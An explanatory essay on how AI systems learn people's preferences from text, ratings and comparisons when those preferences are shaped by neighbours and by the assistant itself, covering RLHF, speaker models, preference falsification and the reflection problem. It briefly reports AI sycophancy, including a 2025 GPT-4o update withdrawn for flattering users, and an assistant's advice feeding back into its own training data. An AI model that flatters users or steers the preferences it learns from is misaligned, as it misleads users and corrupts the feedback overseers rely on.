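# Learning what people prefer from language when preferences are shaped by other people and by the learner

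## What the learner is trying to find out, and from what data

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. Its developers want it to give the answers people would want, but they cannot observe people's preferences directly. They work from language: what people have written, what they type to the assistant, and which of its answers they rate highly. The learner, meaning the AI system and its training process together, infers people's preferences from this material. The inference is harder when people get their views partly from one another, and harder still when they get them partly from the assistant.

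Imagine a town deciding what to do about traffic on its main street. Some residents want to ban cars, some want to keep them, and some would settle for a weekend ban. A company trains an assistant on the residents' posts and letters about the issue. Residents then ask the assistant which option is best, discuss its answers with their neighbors, and post again, and the company retrains the assistant on the new posts. Suppose support for a full ban rises from 40 to 55 percent of the posts. The residents may have thought harder about the question, followed a few respected neighbors, or repeated the assistant's own advice, and the count of posts would be the same in each case.

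The town is invented, but people do ask assistants about such decisions. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 from distinct users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. It also describes training data on guidance for two of its models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and reports that Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. These figures don't measure whether the advice changes people's opinions.

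### Preferences and their expression

A preference, as the word is used here, is a person's ranking of options in a given context. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, a long paper mostly from Google DeepMind on how people judge what conduct fits a situation, put this formally. Option x ranks at least as high as option y in context u if the person, with u in mind and the two options on offer, is at least as likely to choose x. (They model human decisions on the workings of a language model, so "likely" refers to the output of a prediction network in the person's head.)

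This defines a ranking pair by pair, and the pairs need not form a consistent order. Leibo and colleagues describe someone choosing a vacation whose health-conscious side prefers the beach to the mountains, whose adventurous side prefers the mountains to a foreign city, and whose intellectual side prefers the city to the beach. They also expect that a person's choices between two options at a time would seldom match the full ranking that person would give, because order and framing influence both people and language models.

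An expressed preference is what a person says, writes, chooses or rates. It may differ from the preference the person holds, and from other preferences the same person expresses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants said how much seven attributes of an AI response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The survey did not ask about length, formatting or refusal language. Yet among responses to the same prompt, features like these correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text-based proxies for the seven attributes did. These are only correlations, and a long answer may have earned its rating by being thorough. Still, a learner using the survey answers would estimate the same people's preferences differently from one using the ratings.

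A linguistic social environment is a setting in which people learn from one another's words what to do and what to want. Leibo and colleagues model such settings as something like a text role-playing game. The world has a state, and each participant receives a written observation that depends on it. Each participant then writes an action, and the actions together produce the next state. Nobody receives a score. One participant's words can appear in the others' next observations, which is how words come to influence choices. In the town, a neighbor's post and the assistant's answer are both observations for the resident who reads them.

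### Where the data come from

Preference data are the text, comparisons, votes and ratings from which a learner infers preferences. Most of the data is text that people wrote for some other purpose. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both put the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both also list Common Crawl, a repository of web pages. This text could include a letter to the editor about the main street, written to persuade the town rather than to answer a questionnaire. Social media also provides votes. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) point out that when researchers train on posts from sites such as Reddit, the users become raters without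 knowing it.

Paid annotators supply comparisons by reading a prompt and, usually, two responses, then marking the better one. Some projects have shown four responses or as many as nine. In the papers Kirk and colleagues reviewed, which run to early 2023, nearly every team hired crowdworkers, and most gave them no way to record that neither response was any good. Developers publish little about how they collect comparisons now. Anthropic, for example, mentions only "preference data used during reinforcement learning".

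The rest is feedback from users. Anthropic may train on what users submit through thumbs-up, thumbs-down and feedback buttons, and on the chats of users who allow it. OpenAI may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, unless they opt out.

Training uses these data in a fairly standard order, starting with pre-training on the large body of text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the resulting model as a document generator that reflects the biases of its texts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Comparisons and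 thumbs ratings are used in this last stage, and the mix of signals affects how the model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs ratings to an update of GPT-4o, among other changes, and began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

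Text that one model generates, or influences people to write, can become training data for the next. The web crawl used to train GPT-5.5 runs to about December 2025, and OpenAI also used text generated by GPT-5.4. The crawl used for Claude Opus 5 runs to July 2026. Both crawls end well after assistants came into general use, so some of the "human" text must come from people who had already consulted one, though neither company says how much.

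### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of training on comparisons. The developer has the model write several responses to each prompt and has annotators say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every response a number, its score, in such a way that the scores account for the annotators' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B, it reads

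P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that the probability is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a difference of 2 about 88. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that the annotators in fact made come out as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that it writes responses with high scores.

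The formula implies that the difference between two scores equals the log odds that A wins, that is, the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. The scores therefore can't distinguish disagreement among annotators from uncertainty within each one. Suppose A argues for the full ban on cars and wins three quarters of the comparisons. The difference then settles at the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, whether three annotators in four firmly want the ban and the fourth firmly opposes it, or all four waver and would each pick A three times out of four. No scores fit the vacation cycle, because the beach would need a higher score than the mountains, the mountains a higher score than the city, and the city a higher score than the beach. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF, doesn't use a separate reward model but fits the same formula to the same sort of comparisons.

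### What the scores take for granted

The method treats the scores as facts about people that exist before anyone asks the question and that the system does not alter. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether such facts exist beforehand. They write that RLHF assumes each annotator has a preference about the response and that the task captures it. They challenge this assumption with sixty years of survey research, starting with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. In their own analysis of two RLHF datasets, dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

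We can conclude from those numbers that the label depends a good deal on which annotators the developer keeps, but not that the remaining annotators have real preferences about what they were asked to judge. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a person can be perfectly consistent while reading "helpful" in a sense nobody intended. They also grant that it is reasonable to assume annotators have real preferences where one response is clearly better. Someone comparing working code with broken code has a preference to report, whereas someone comparing two essays on the main street may be making up her mind as she reads.

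Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing methods model a person's preferences with one fixed reward function, even though real preferences change during use and the system can cause those changes.

The assumption can fail at three points. One is expression, because what people express leaves out part of what they prefer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that a comparison does not record why the annotator chose as she did, how strongly she felt, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public good. They read 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. People also often separated what the AI should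 do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction that a choice between two responses cannot record.

Other people also shape the preference itself. Leibo and colleagues hold that the vast majority of human behavior has social causes and that preferences are mostly social constructions. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, survey a wide range of work in psychology and economics on how people build their preferences through interaction, including by being asked about them. A resident who came round to the ban after a long talk with her neighbor still wants it, but the standard fitting procedure wrongly treats her choice as independent of her neighbor's. If forty residents have all followed one persuasive neighbor, their forty posts reveal much less than forty independent posts would about what the town would want after hearing someone else.

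The learner can also influence people's preferences. If it only read what people wrote, it would add nothing to the influence they already have on one another. Once it gives advice, it creates a feedback loop in which its outputs change people, and what they then say becomes its training data. A full ranking from every resident, with reasons, would supply most of what people leave unsaid, but it would not show which rankings came from a neighbor and which from the assistant's advice last spring.

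The problem takes its name from "The challenge of learning preferences in a social linguistic environment", section 5.6.4 of the December 2024 paper by Leibo and colleagues. The section's argument is narrower than its heading. People mostly say what they would choose first and rarely give the rest of their ranking, so anyone who learns from their words hears about the extremes and seldom about the option in between. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a person whose four social identities favor two different choices. In the town, the weekend ban could be nearly everyone's second choice and hardly appear in the posts. They present this as one of many mechanisms that could produce polarization, and they have in mind people learning from other people. The section doesn't discuss retraining an AI system on the words of those it has advised. Other researchers analyzed that loop, including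 Carroll and colleagues earlier the same year. Leibo and colleagues cite Carroll's work for a different point, that people's preferences are inconsistent over time.

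## What people's words reveal about their preferences, and what they omit

Leibo and colleagues imagine a person who is a communist, a Christian, a cowboy and a computational biologist. Each of these four groups ranks three actions he could take. The communists and the cowboys rank a1 first, a2 second and a3 third, while the Christians and the computational biologists rank them in the reverse order. Each group tells him only its first choice ("a1 is how we do it around here"), so he hears a1 from two groups, a3 from two groups, and a2 from none. Leibo and colleagues conclude that he will learn to take one extreme or the other. They expect habit to make this worse, because probably only the top choices come up often enough to become habits.

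They write that the speakers would prefer a2 to both extremes, but in the rankings they print, every group puts one of the extremes above it. If each option gets 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, then a1 gets 2 + 2 + 0 + 0, a3 gets 0 + 0 + 2 + 2, and a2 gets 1 from each group, so all three have 4 points. Votes between any two of the options also tie, two groups against two. So even the full rankings would have given the person no reason to favor a2. He would have learned from them that a2 was tied with the other two, information that is lost in speech.

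The same four remarks could also have come from groups that all rank a2 last. In that case, a2 would score zero and lose both of its votes 4–0. A thousand more remarks of this kind would not help a learner tell the two cases apart.

The argument is stronger with a fifth speaker, who ranks a2 over a1 over a3.

| Option | Times anyone mentions it | Points | Result against each rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
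| a1 | 2 | 5 | loses to a2 by 2 to 3, beats a3 by 3 to 2 |
| a2 | 1 | 6 | beats a1 by 3 to 2, beats a3 by 3 to 2 |
| a3 | 2 | 4 | loses to a1 by 2 to 3, loses to a2 by 2 to 3 |

Now a2 has the most points and would beat either alternative in a one-on-one vote, but it gets only one in five mentions. In the town, a1 could be the full ban on cars, a2 the weekend ban, and a3 the street as it is. A learner that counted posts would rank the weekend ban last, and it would do further harm if it then recommended the most common answer to everyone who asked.

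### Inferring a preference from the choice of words

Counting mentions misses much of what people's words reveal about their preferences. A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" could have called the same flight "the expensive flight". Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* that her choice of words suggests she cares about the airline and may still like cheap flights when JetBlue has them.

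A learner can use such hints if it has a speaker model, which gives the probability that a person with a certain preference would say a certain thing. Bayes' rule turns the model around:

P(preference | words) ∝ P(words | preference) × P(preference)

The last term is how probable the preference seemed beforehand. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner calculates the right-hand side for every preference it considers, then scales the results to add up to 1. The method comes from research on how people understand one another. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *How to talk so AI will learn* with an example in which Alice says she ate some of the cookies. Bob infers that she didn't eat all of them, because then she would have said "all". They also warn that Bob will draw the wrong conclusion if he has the wrong model of how Alice talks.

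Their experiment had 99 people act as guides for tourists foraging for mushrooms. The researchers told the guides how many points each color and texture was worth. For each of 28 tourists, the guide chose one message from a menu of instructions (e.g. take the spotted red mushroom) and descriptions (e.g. spots are worth one point). Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see, then zero, one or three patches that the guide could not see. Nearly all the guides used both kinds of message. They favored instructions when the tourist was visiting only the visible patch, and descriptions when the tourist would later have to choose alone.

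Several artificial learners then received the guides' messages. One took them at face value and earned an average of 0.79 points per choice on new patches, where a chooser who knew all the values would earn 1.75. The best learner, which earned 0.94, inverted a speaker model and also inferred from each message how far ahead the guide was thinking. Two others used the same speaker model but assumed that guides always thought a fixed distance ahead, and they earned 0.83 and 0.91. So even when cooperative speakers chose their messages from a menu, a mistaken assumption about what the speaker was trying to do could eliminate most of the gain over taking messages at face value.

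Lin and colleagues used free text from pairs of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One member of each pair received a secret set of likes and dislikes about eight features of flights, including price, airline and number of stops. That person described the flight they wanted from a set of three, and the partner had to book the right one in later sets with as little further help as possible. The speaker model assumes that people choose their words both to get the right flight now and to tell the partner what to look for in future. Given a game's messages, the learner picked the best flight from new sets of three 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for a version that considered only which flight the speaker meant and 33 percent for guessing.

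That is about as good as knowing three of the eight features exactly and nothing about the others, which gives 60.2 percent. The speakers mostly mentioned the features they felt most strongly about and often repeated them in later rounds, so their words added little information about the rest. The test games were also the 91 highest-scoring of 813, in which the two people had understood each other best.

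*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) treats what a speaker leaves out as evidence. Its learner collected colored shapes while a human teacher commented in a chat window. After each comment, the learner lowered its estimate of every feature the teacher had not mentioned, and it took a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise. With these two rules it reached 42.8 percent of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7 percent without them and 44.3 percent for human learners. The rule about omissions makes sense there because a helpful teacher mentions what matters. In the four-identity example, the same rule would lower the learner's estimate of a2 after every remark.

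### What has changed since

Recent systems use large language models to handle the difficulty of estimating how likely a person is to say a particular sentence. *QuickLAP* (2025), on semi-autonomous machines that people correct by hand and by voice, calls it infeasible to model directly how people produce free-form remarks. Instead, it uses a language model to estimate which preferences a remark bears on, in which direction to shift them, and with how much confidence. *Where and What* (2026), on recommending items in conversation, stays closer to the original method by comparing how likely the user's words would be if she liked an item with how likely they would be if she disliked it. Its formal model also allows the user's preferences to change from one turn to the next.

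Language models don't do this sort of inference well without specific training. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that they often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. It describes how *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a model to imitate an ideal reasoner that applies Bayes' rule, including the wrong guesses that reasoner makes for lack of evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) retested the resulting models on recommending flights, the task they had been trained for. A model trained this way made the same recommendation as the ideal reasoner 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for an otherwise identical model trained on the users' true choices.

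This improves the updating, but it doesn't solve how to interpret speech. The models in that test were given the user's flight choices but no remarks. The simulated user's preference never changed, and it always chose the flight that best matched that preference. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced three of the five choices with random ones, both models agreed with the ideal reasoner less often.

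### Speakers who persuade, please or conform

In the mushroom, flight and colored-shape experiments, the researchers told people what to want and asked them to help the learner. Residents posting about their main street may have other aims. Suppose a resident posts "ban cars", and the learner has to infer whether her first choice is the full ban or the weekend ban, which it initially considers equally likely. Suppose also that people who want the full ban post this nine times out of ten. The correct inference then depends on how often people who want the weekend ban post it too. The frequencies below are invented.

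| Why someone who wants the weekend ban might post "ban cars" | How often | Probability that the writer wants the full ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loose wording | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| To please a campaigner who asked | 3 in 10 | 75% |
| As an opening bid, expecting to settle for less | 6 in 10 | 60% |
| Because everyone on the street says so | 9 in 10 | 50% |

In the last row, the post carries no information about what a resident wants, since both kinds of resident write it equally often. A learner that assumes the first row when the last row is true will be badly wrong. Suppose half the residents want each ban and all of them conform. Then 90 percent of the posts say "ban cars", and the learner can account for that only by concluding that every resident wants the full ban, a conclusion it will hold more confidently as it sees more posts.

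A listener who knows the speaker's aim can correct for it. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) model a speaker who balances giving the listener true beliefs with moving the listener toward a chosen conclusion. Their listener uses this model to reason backward from what the speaker says, so a weak argument from a committed advocate counts against the advocate's case, because the advocate would have used a better argument if one existed.

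An experiment tested the idea with a game about five hidden sticks. Each contestant gained by convincing a judge that the sticks were long on average, or that they were short, and could reveal one stick. Of the 723 participants, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. When these participants acted as judges and saw a stick that only weakly supported the contestant's claim, because it was just slightly longer or shorter than the midpoint, their average rating was 34.7, on a scale where 50 meant undecided and lower numbers meant leaning against the claim. The other 238 participants, who did not expect the strongest evidence first, averaged 50.1 after seeing the same weak evidence.

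The judges had an advantage over a learner reading posts, because they knew from the rules what each contestant was after. The learner usually has to find out a resident's aim, which is hard to separate from her preference. A sincere demand for a full ban can read exactly like an opening bid. The sticks also had a true average length, which didn't depend on the contestant's tastes. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that uses a language model to infer what people believe and want, does consider the speaker's goal when it judges how likely a remark is. If that goal is to help others, the system is instructed to treat a remark as likely when it strictly reflects what the speaker believes. That rule is reasonable for a helper, but it would mislead a learner that mistook a campaigner for a helper.

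However, there is some evidence that people will tell the truth even when exaggerating would help the listener more. The guides in the mushroom experiment could have told tourists that spots were worth two points when they were worth one. The speaker model predicted that they sometimes would, because the exaggeration leads to better choices, but the guides regularly chose the true statement. They had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, though, and the same can't be assumed of people in a public quarrel.

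People sometimes conform by publicly expressing a preference that differs from what they privately want, because of the social pressure they perceive. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and set out the theory in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Their private preferences don't change, which distinguishes falsification from persuasion.

Kuran's theory also explains how public opinion can change suddenly when private opinion has not. Take ten residents who all privately dislike the full ban. One will say so whatever happens. The others will speak only after enough people have done so before them: two of them wait for two people, one waits for three, one for four, and so on up to nine. The first resident speaks, nobody joins him, and the posts show one objector. Now make one of the two who were waiting for two people a little braver, so that she waits for only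 one. She joins the first resident, which makes two, so the next joins, and the next, until all ten have objected. A learner trained on the posts before and after would report a collapse in support for the ban, although nobody's private preference changed. (The numbers are illustrative.)

### People who say little or nothing

A full speaker model would also need the probability that a person with a given preference says anything. Only a minority of people post, and a smaller group within that minority writes most of the posts. The Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) found that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80 percent of that group's tweets. The share may be different on other sites, or on Twitter now that it has become X, but a small group can write most of the posts on any site that lets people post as often as they like.

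In a town with 100 residents and 100 posts, that proportion means ten residents write 80 of the posts. Another 20 residents write one each. If eight of the ten frequent posters and 30 percent of the other 90 residents want the full ban, 35 residents want it in total. Yet 70 of the 100 posts favor it, assuming the frequent posters all write equally often and the 20 occasional posters are typical of the 90.

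Counting each account once instead of each post reduces the error, giving 14 supporters among 30 accounts, or 47 percent. The remaining error comes from the 70 people who never wrote, and reweighting the posts can't fix it without some outside knowledge of what those people think. Thumbs ratings have the same weakness, since they come only from users who choose to click.

### Asking for rankings and reasons

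A developer could ask people for more than they volunteer. Asking the five speakers for full rankings would recover everything in the first table, including the lead of a2. The developer could also reach people who never post by choosing whom to ask. But ranking becomes laborious as options multiply, because ten options make 45 pairs. Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. In the original four-speaker example, suppose each speaker's top choice is worth 10 to them and their last choice 0. Their rankings are the same whether a2 is worth 9 or 1 to each of them, but a2 totals 36 in the first case and 4 in the second, against 20 for either extreme.

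From people's reasons, the learner can infer what they would think of options that nobody mentioned. One resident wants the full ban because of the fumes outside the school, and another because she would like a Saturday market in the street. Their votes are identical, but a weekend ban would give the second almost everything she wants and do nothing for the first, since the school is closed at weekends.

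In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a learner on what people omit as well as what they say. They ask a person which of two examples she prefers, which she prefers on each feature, and which features mattered to her choice. The learner assumes that the features she left out made no difference. If she prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only smell, the learner swaps their colors, their weights, or both, and adds each new pair to the training data with the same mushroom preferred. If only one of six features matters, a single answer can yield up to 31 extra comparisons.

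With simulated users, this method needed fewer comparisons to reach an accurate reward model than training on plain comparisons did, and the benefit was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better with the messages about flights that Lin and colleagues had collected, after GPT-4 had identified the features each message referred to. The method can go wrong because it assumes that features a person doesn't mention are irrelevant. If she cared about color but forgot to say so, the learner generates false comparisons from her answer. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by assuming only that the feature is irrelevant to the pair in question, using the values that appear in that pair. They acknowledge that swapping features may be difficult with text, because one can't simply exchange the toxicity of one answer for that of another. Swapping also requires that people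 value features separately, which isn't the case if, for example, someone likes the weekend ban only if the buses run late.

The burden on users is less certain than the gain in accuracy. In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, those who answered feature questions without describing what mattered found the task harder and took longer than those who only compared examples. Those who also gave descriptions showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. But groups of 12 are usually too small to detect anything short of a large difference, so this is weak evidence that giving descriptions adds no burden.

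An assistant can ask fewer questions by asking only when the answer would affect its decision. In *Value of Information* (2026), an assistant helping someone choose a flight can ask a multiple-choice question about one aspect of the person's preferences that will help it decide among the available flights. The paper compares this with an assistant that isn't allowed to ask anything. In the prompt for that version, the user says "My preferences are fixed" and tells the assistant to infer them.

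More detailed questions don't remove people's motives to mislead, either. A resident who is afraid to oppose the ban in public will be just as afraid to oppose it in a longer questionnaire if her neighbors can read her answers, and she can invent reasons as easily as she can repeat a slogan. Keeping her answers private would probably do more to make them honest than asking for more detail.

A learner also can't tell from people's candid reasons where their preferences came from. A resident whose neighbor persuaded her to worry about the fumes will truthfully cite the fumes, and so will someone who measured the air. The experiments are an extreme case because the researchers gave the guides, the travelers and the people comparing mushrooms their preferences, and a learner could not have discovered this from the participants' comparisons or descriptions.

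## How people shape one another's preferences, and why text does not show it

On some of the town's streets nearly everyone who posts wants the full ban, and on others hardly anyone does. Neighbors may agree because they persuaded one another, because similar households chose the same street, or because they all saw the same truck hit a bicycle. The posts could read alike in each case, but if an assistant changed a few residents' minds, the change would spread only where neighbors influence one another.

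### The reflection problem

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, studied what data on people's behavior can reveal about their influence on one another. He called the difficulty he found the reflection problem, and the journal version of the paper came out in 1993. In the fuller form of the model, a person's outcome depends on her group's average outcome, her group's average traits and her own traits:

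y = a + b·ȳ + c·z̄ + d·z + u

Let y be a resident's support for the full ban on a scale from 0 to 100, and ȳ the average support on her street. Let z be 1 if she has a child at the school and 0 if she doesn't, so that z̄ is the share of residents on her street who have a child there. The term u covers everything else and averages zero on every street. The number b is the influence of her neighbors' support, or how much her own support rises when theirs does. The number c is the effect of living among families, whatever those families think. For example, she may want the ban because she watches children cross the road every morning. The number d is the effect of having a child at the school herself.

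Taking the average of both sides over a street gives ȳ = a + b·ȳ + (c + d)·z̄. As long as b is not 1, the solution is

ȳ = (a + (c + d)·z̄) / (1 − b)

so a street's average support depends only on its share of parents. Putting this back into the first equation gives

y = a/(1 − b) + [(c + b·d)/(1 − b)]·z̄ + d·z + u

The data can supply three numbers, the constant and the multipliers of z̄ and z, but the model has four unknowns. One of them, d, is the multiplier of z, which leaves two numbers from which to work out a, b and c.

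Suppose the constant is 30 and both multipliers are 20. These numbers would arise if residents influenced one another and living among families had no effect, with a = 15, b = 0.5, c = 0 and d = 20. They would also arise if living among families had an effect and residents did not influence one another, with a = 30, b = 0, c = 20 and d = 20. Both versions predict the same support for every resident of every street, so no amount of data on more residents or streets could determine b. Statisticians say that such data do not identify b.

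The two versions give different results once something changes. If a report on air quality directly raises everyone's support by 5 points, average support rises by 5 points where there is no influence. Where b is 0.5, it rises by 10, because each resident also responds to the rise among her neighbors. A developer would need to know b to predict how much an assistant's advice would change average support on the street.

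Manski called this the reflection problem because the model explains an individual's behavior by the group's average behavior, which is like explaining a person's movements by their blurred reflection in a mirror. The average is calculated from the same people whose behavior it is supposed to explain.

The algebra also depends on the learner knowing whose average matters to whom. Manski showed that a researcher who doesn't know this can't work it out from behavior, or even tell whether social influence exists. His example is achievement at school. If the researcher assumes that students look to others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit the claim that students match their group and that ability has no direct effect. If she assumes that students look to everyone of their ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity both affect achievement directly, the same data will fit the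 claim that the group has no influence. Posts seldom record what the writer had been reading, so a learner usually has the same problem.

There are solutions, but they all need knowledge from elsewhere. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the problem arises in a special case, and that b becomes identifiable when people respond to several groups, such as the next street as well as their own. Timing can also help. If influence takes a week and the learner sees the street before opinions settle, last week's average is no longer a fixed function of the share of parents. But the learner must know that influence takes a week rather than a day or a year.

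### Similar people become friends

Even with data on who knows whom and who posted first, a learner generally can't tell whether friends influence one another or were already alike. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves this. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is the spread of behavior through those ties. The paper's example is two friends, Ian and Joey, and the question parents ask: if Joey jumped off a bridge, would Ian jump too? Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. He might also jump because they share a taste for thrills, which made them friends through a love of roller coasters and also leads them both to jump off bridges. Or they might both jump because the bridge is collapsing.

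Suppose nobody has measured who likes thrills. Joey jumped yesterday, so he probably likes them. Thrill-seekers tend to befriend one another, so his friend Ian probably likes them too, which makes Ian more likely to jump today. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's, even if it had no effect on Ian. This is confounding, in which a hidden common cause makes an association misleading about cause and effect. Knowing who jumped first doesn't remove the confounding, and neither does accounting for Ian's past behavior.

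One-sided friendships can suggest influence where there is none. Some researchers had hoped to use them to detect influence, reasoning that if Ian names Joey as a friend and Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared background should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. A hidden trait affected both friendships and behavior, and people tended to name friends near the middle of the range on that trait. Influence appeared stronger from the named friend to the person naming them than in reverse in about 77 percent of 5,000 runs, where a sound test would have given about half.

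They also showed the reverse error, which matters more for learning which kinds of people prefer what. In another simulation, each person had a fixed trait, such as social class, and people with the same trait were more likely to know each other. Everyone started with red or black, chosen by coin flip. One at a time, people then picked an acquaintance at random and nearly always copied that person's choice. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, yet after 3,000 steps one color had become associated with one of the groups. In one run, the association was statistically significant in one direction, later in the other, and then reversed again. A learner trained on one snapshot would have inferred that people of one kind prefer red, and on a later snapshot that they prefer black.

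Measuring the hidden traits would solve the problem, but a learner only needs to measure whatever carries their effect either on behavior or on who befriends whom. It's hard to know whether it has measured enough. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of people adopting an online service, which matched users on 46 characteristics before comparing those whose contacts had adopted it with those whose contacts had not. If an unmeasured trait affected both friendship and adoption, the study would still have counted its effect as influence.

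*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weight then changes because of the injuries. It argues that researchers generally can't control for all such causes unless they collect the data themselves and can pay for very detailed records. People who know each other also share surroundings, so a new bus route could change a whole street's opinion of the ban in a week even if none of the neighbors talked to each other.

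A large collection of posts might reveal more about its writers than 46 characteristics do. But saying that it reveals enough still requires an assumption about those people that the posts can't confirm.

### The same words from different starting points

A learner that accounts for social influence must also account for how strong it is. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) models influence in rounds. People's initial opinions depend on outside conditions, such as individual and group characteristics. In each later round, a person's opinion is a mixture of those conditions and the opinions that she and others held in the previous round. The rounds continue until opinions stop changing.

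Take two residents whose initial opinions are s₁ and s₂, on a scale where 0 means keeping the street as it is and 1 means the full ban. Each gives weight w to the other's latest opinion and 1 − w to her own initial one. Once they settle, their expressed opinions x₁ and x₂ satisfy

x₁ = (1 − w)·s₁ + w·x₂

x₂ = (1 − w)·s₂ + w·x₁

Suppose the initial opinions are 0 and 1 and w is 0.5, so that each person gives equal weight to her own initial opinion and the other's current one. After one round both are at 0.5. Each is still drawn toward her own starting point, so in the next round they move to 0.25 and 0.75, and then to 0.375 and 0.625. They eventually settle at 1/3 and 2/3, closer together than they started but still in disagreement.

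Other pairs of residents would end up expressing exactly the same opinions.

| Weight the first resident gives the second | Weight the second gives the first | Initial opinions | Average initial opinion | Expressed opinions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 and 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.222 and 0.778 | 0.5 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
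| 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 and 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 and 0.667 |

When the two people influence each other equally, their average initial opinion is always 0.5, the same as the average of the opinions they express. A learner that needs only the average could then ignore influence. It couldn't when one person is more persuasive, because the same two posts are compatible with an average initial opinion of one third, one half or two thirds, depending on who influenced whom.

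A learner could get the two residents' initial opinions from posts they wrote before they first talked. If it missed the start but saw several rounds, it could also work out the weights, provided the model was right and the weights stayed the same. Most collections of text don't allow this, because people had been talking long before they posted. The equations also fit either persuasion or the preference falsification Kuran described.

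### Experiments on songs and votes

Manski names two sources of evidence other than records of behavior. One is what people say about why they act as they do, though they often leave out who persuaded them. The other is experiments. If researchers randomly select who sees other people's choices, hidden similarities can't explain why those who saw them behave differently from those who didn't.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran a music site where 14,341 participants could rate and download songs they hadn't heard of. Some participants knew what earlier participants had chosen and others did not. Those who knew were split among separate copies of the market, each with its own download counts, so the researchers could see whether the same songs succeeded every time. Stronger social influence widened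 the gap between successful and unsuccessful songs and made success harder to predict. The researchers found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that any other result was possible. So the download counts contained some information about what people would have chosen by themselves, mostly about the best and worst songs.

A later experiment in the same kind of market, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), distorted the information about songs' popularity. This weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity. It also reduced the total number of downloads, rather than only shifting them from one song to another.

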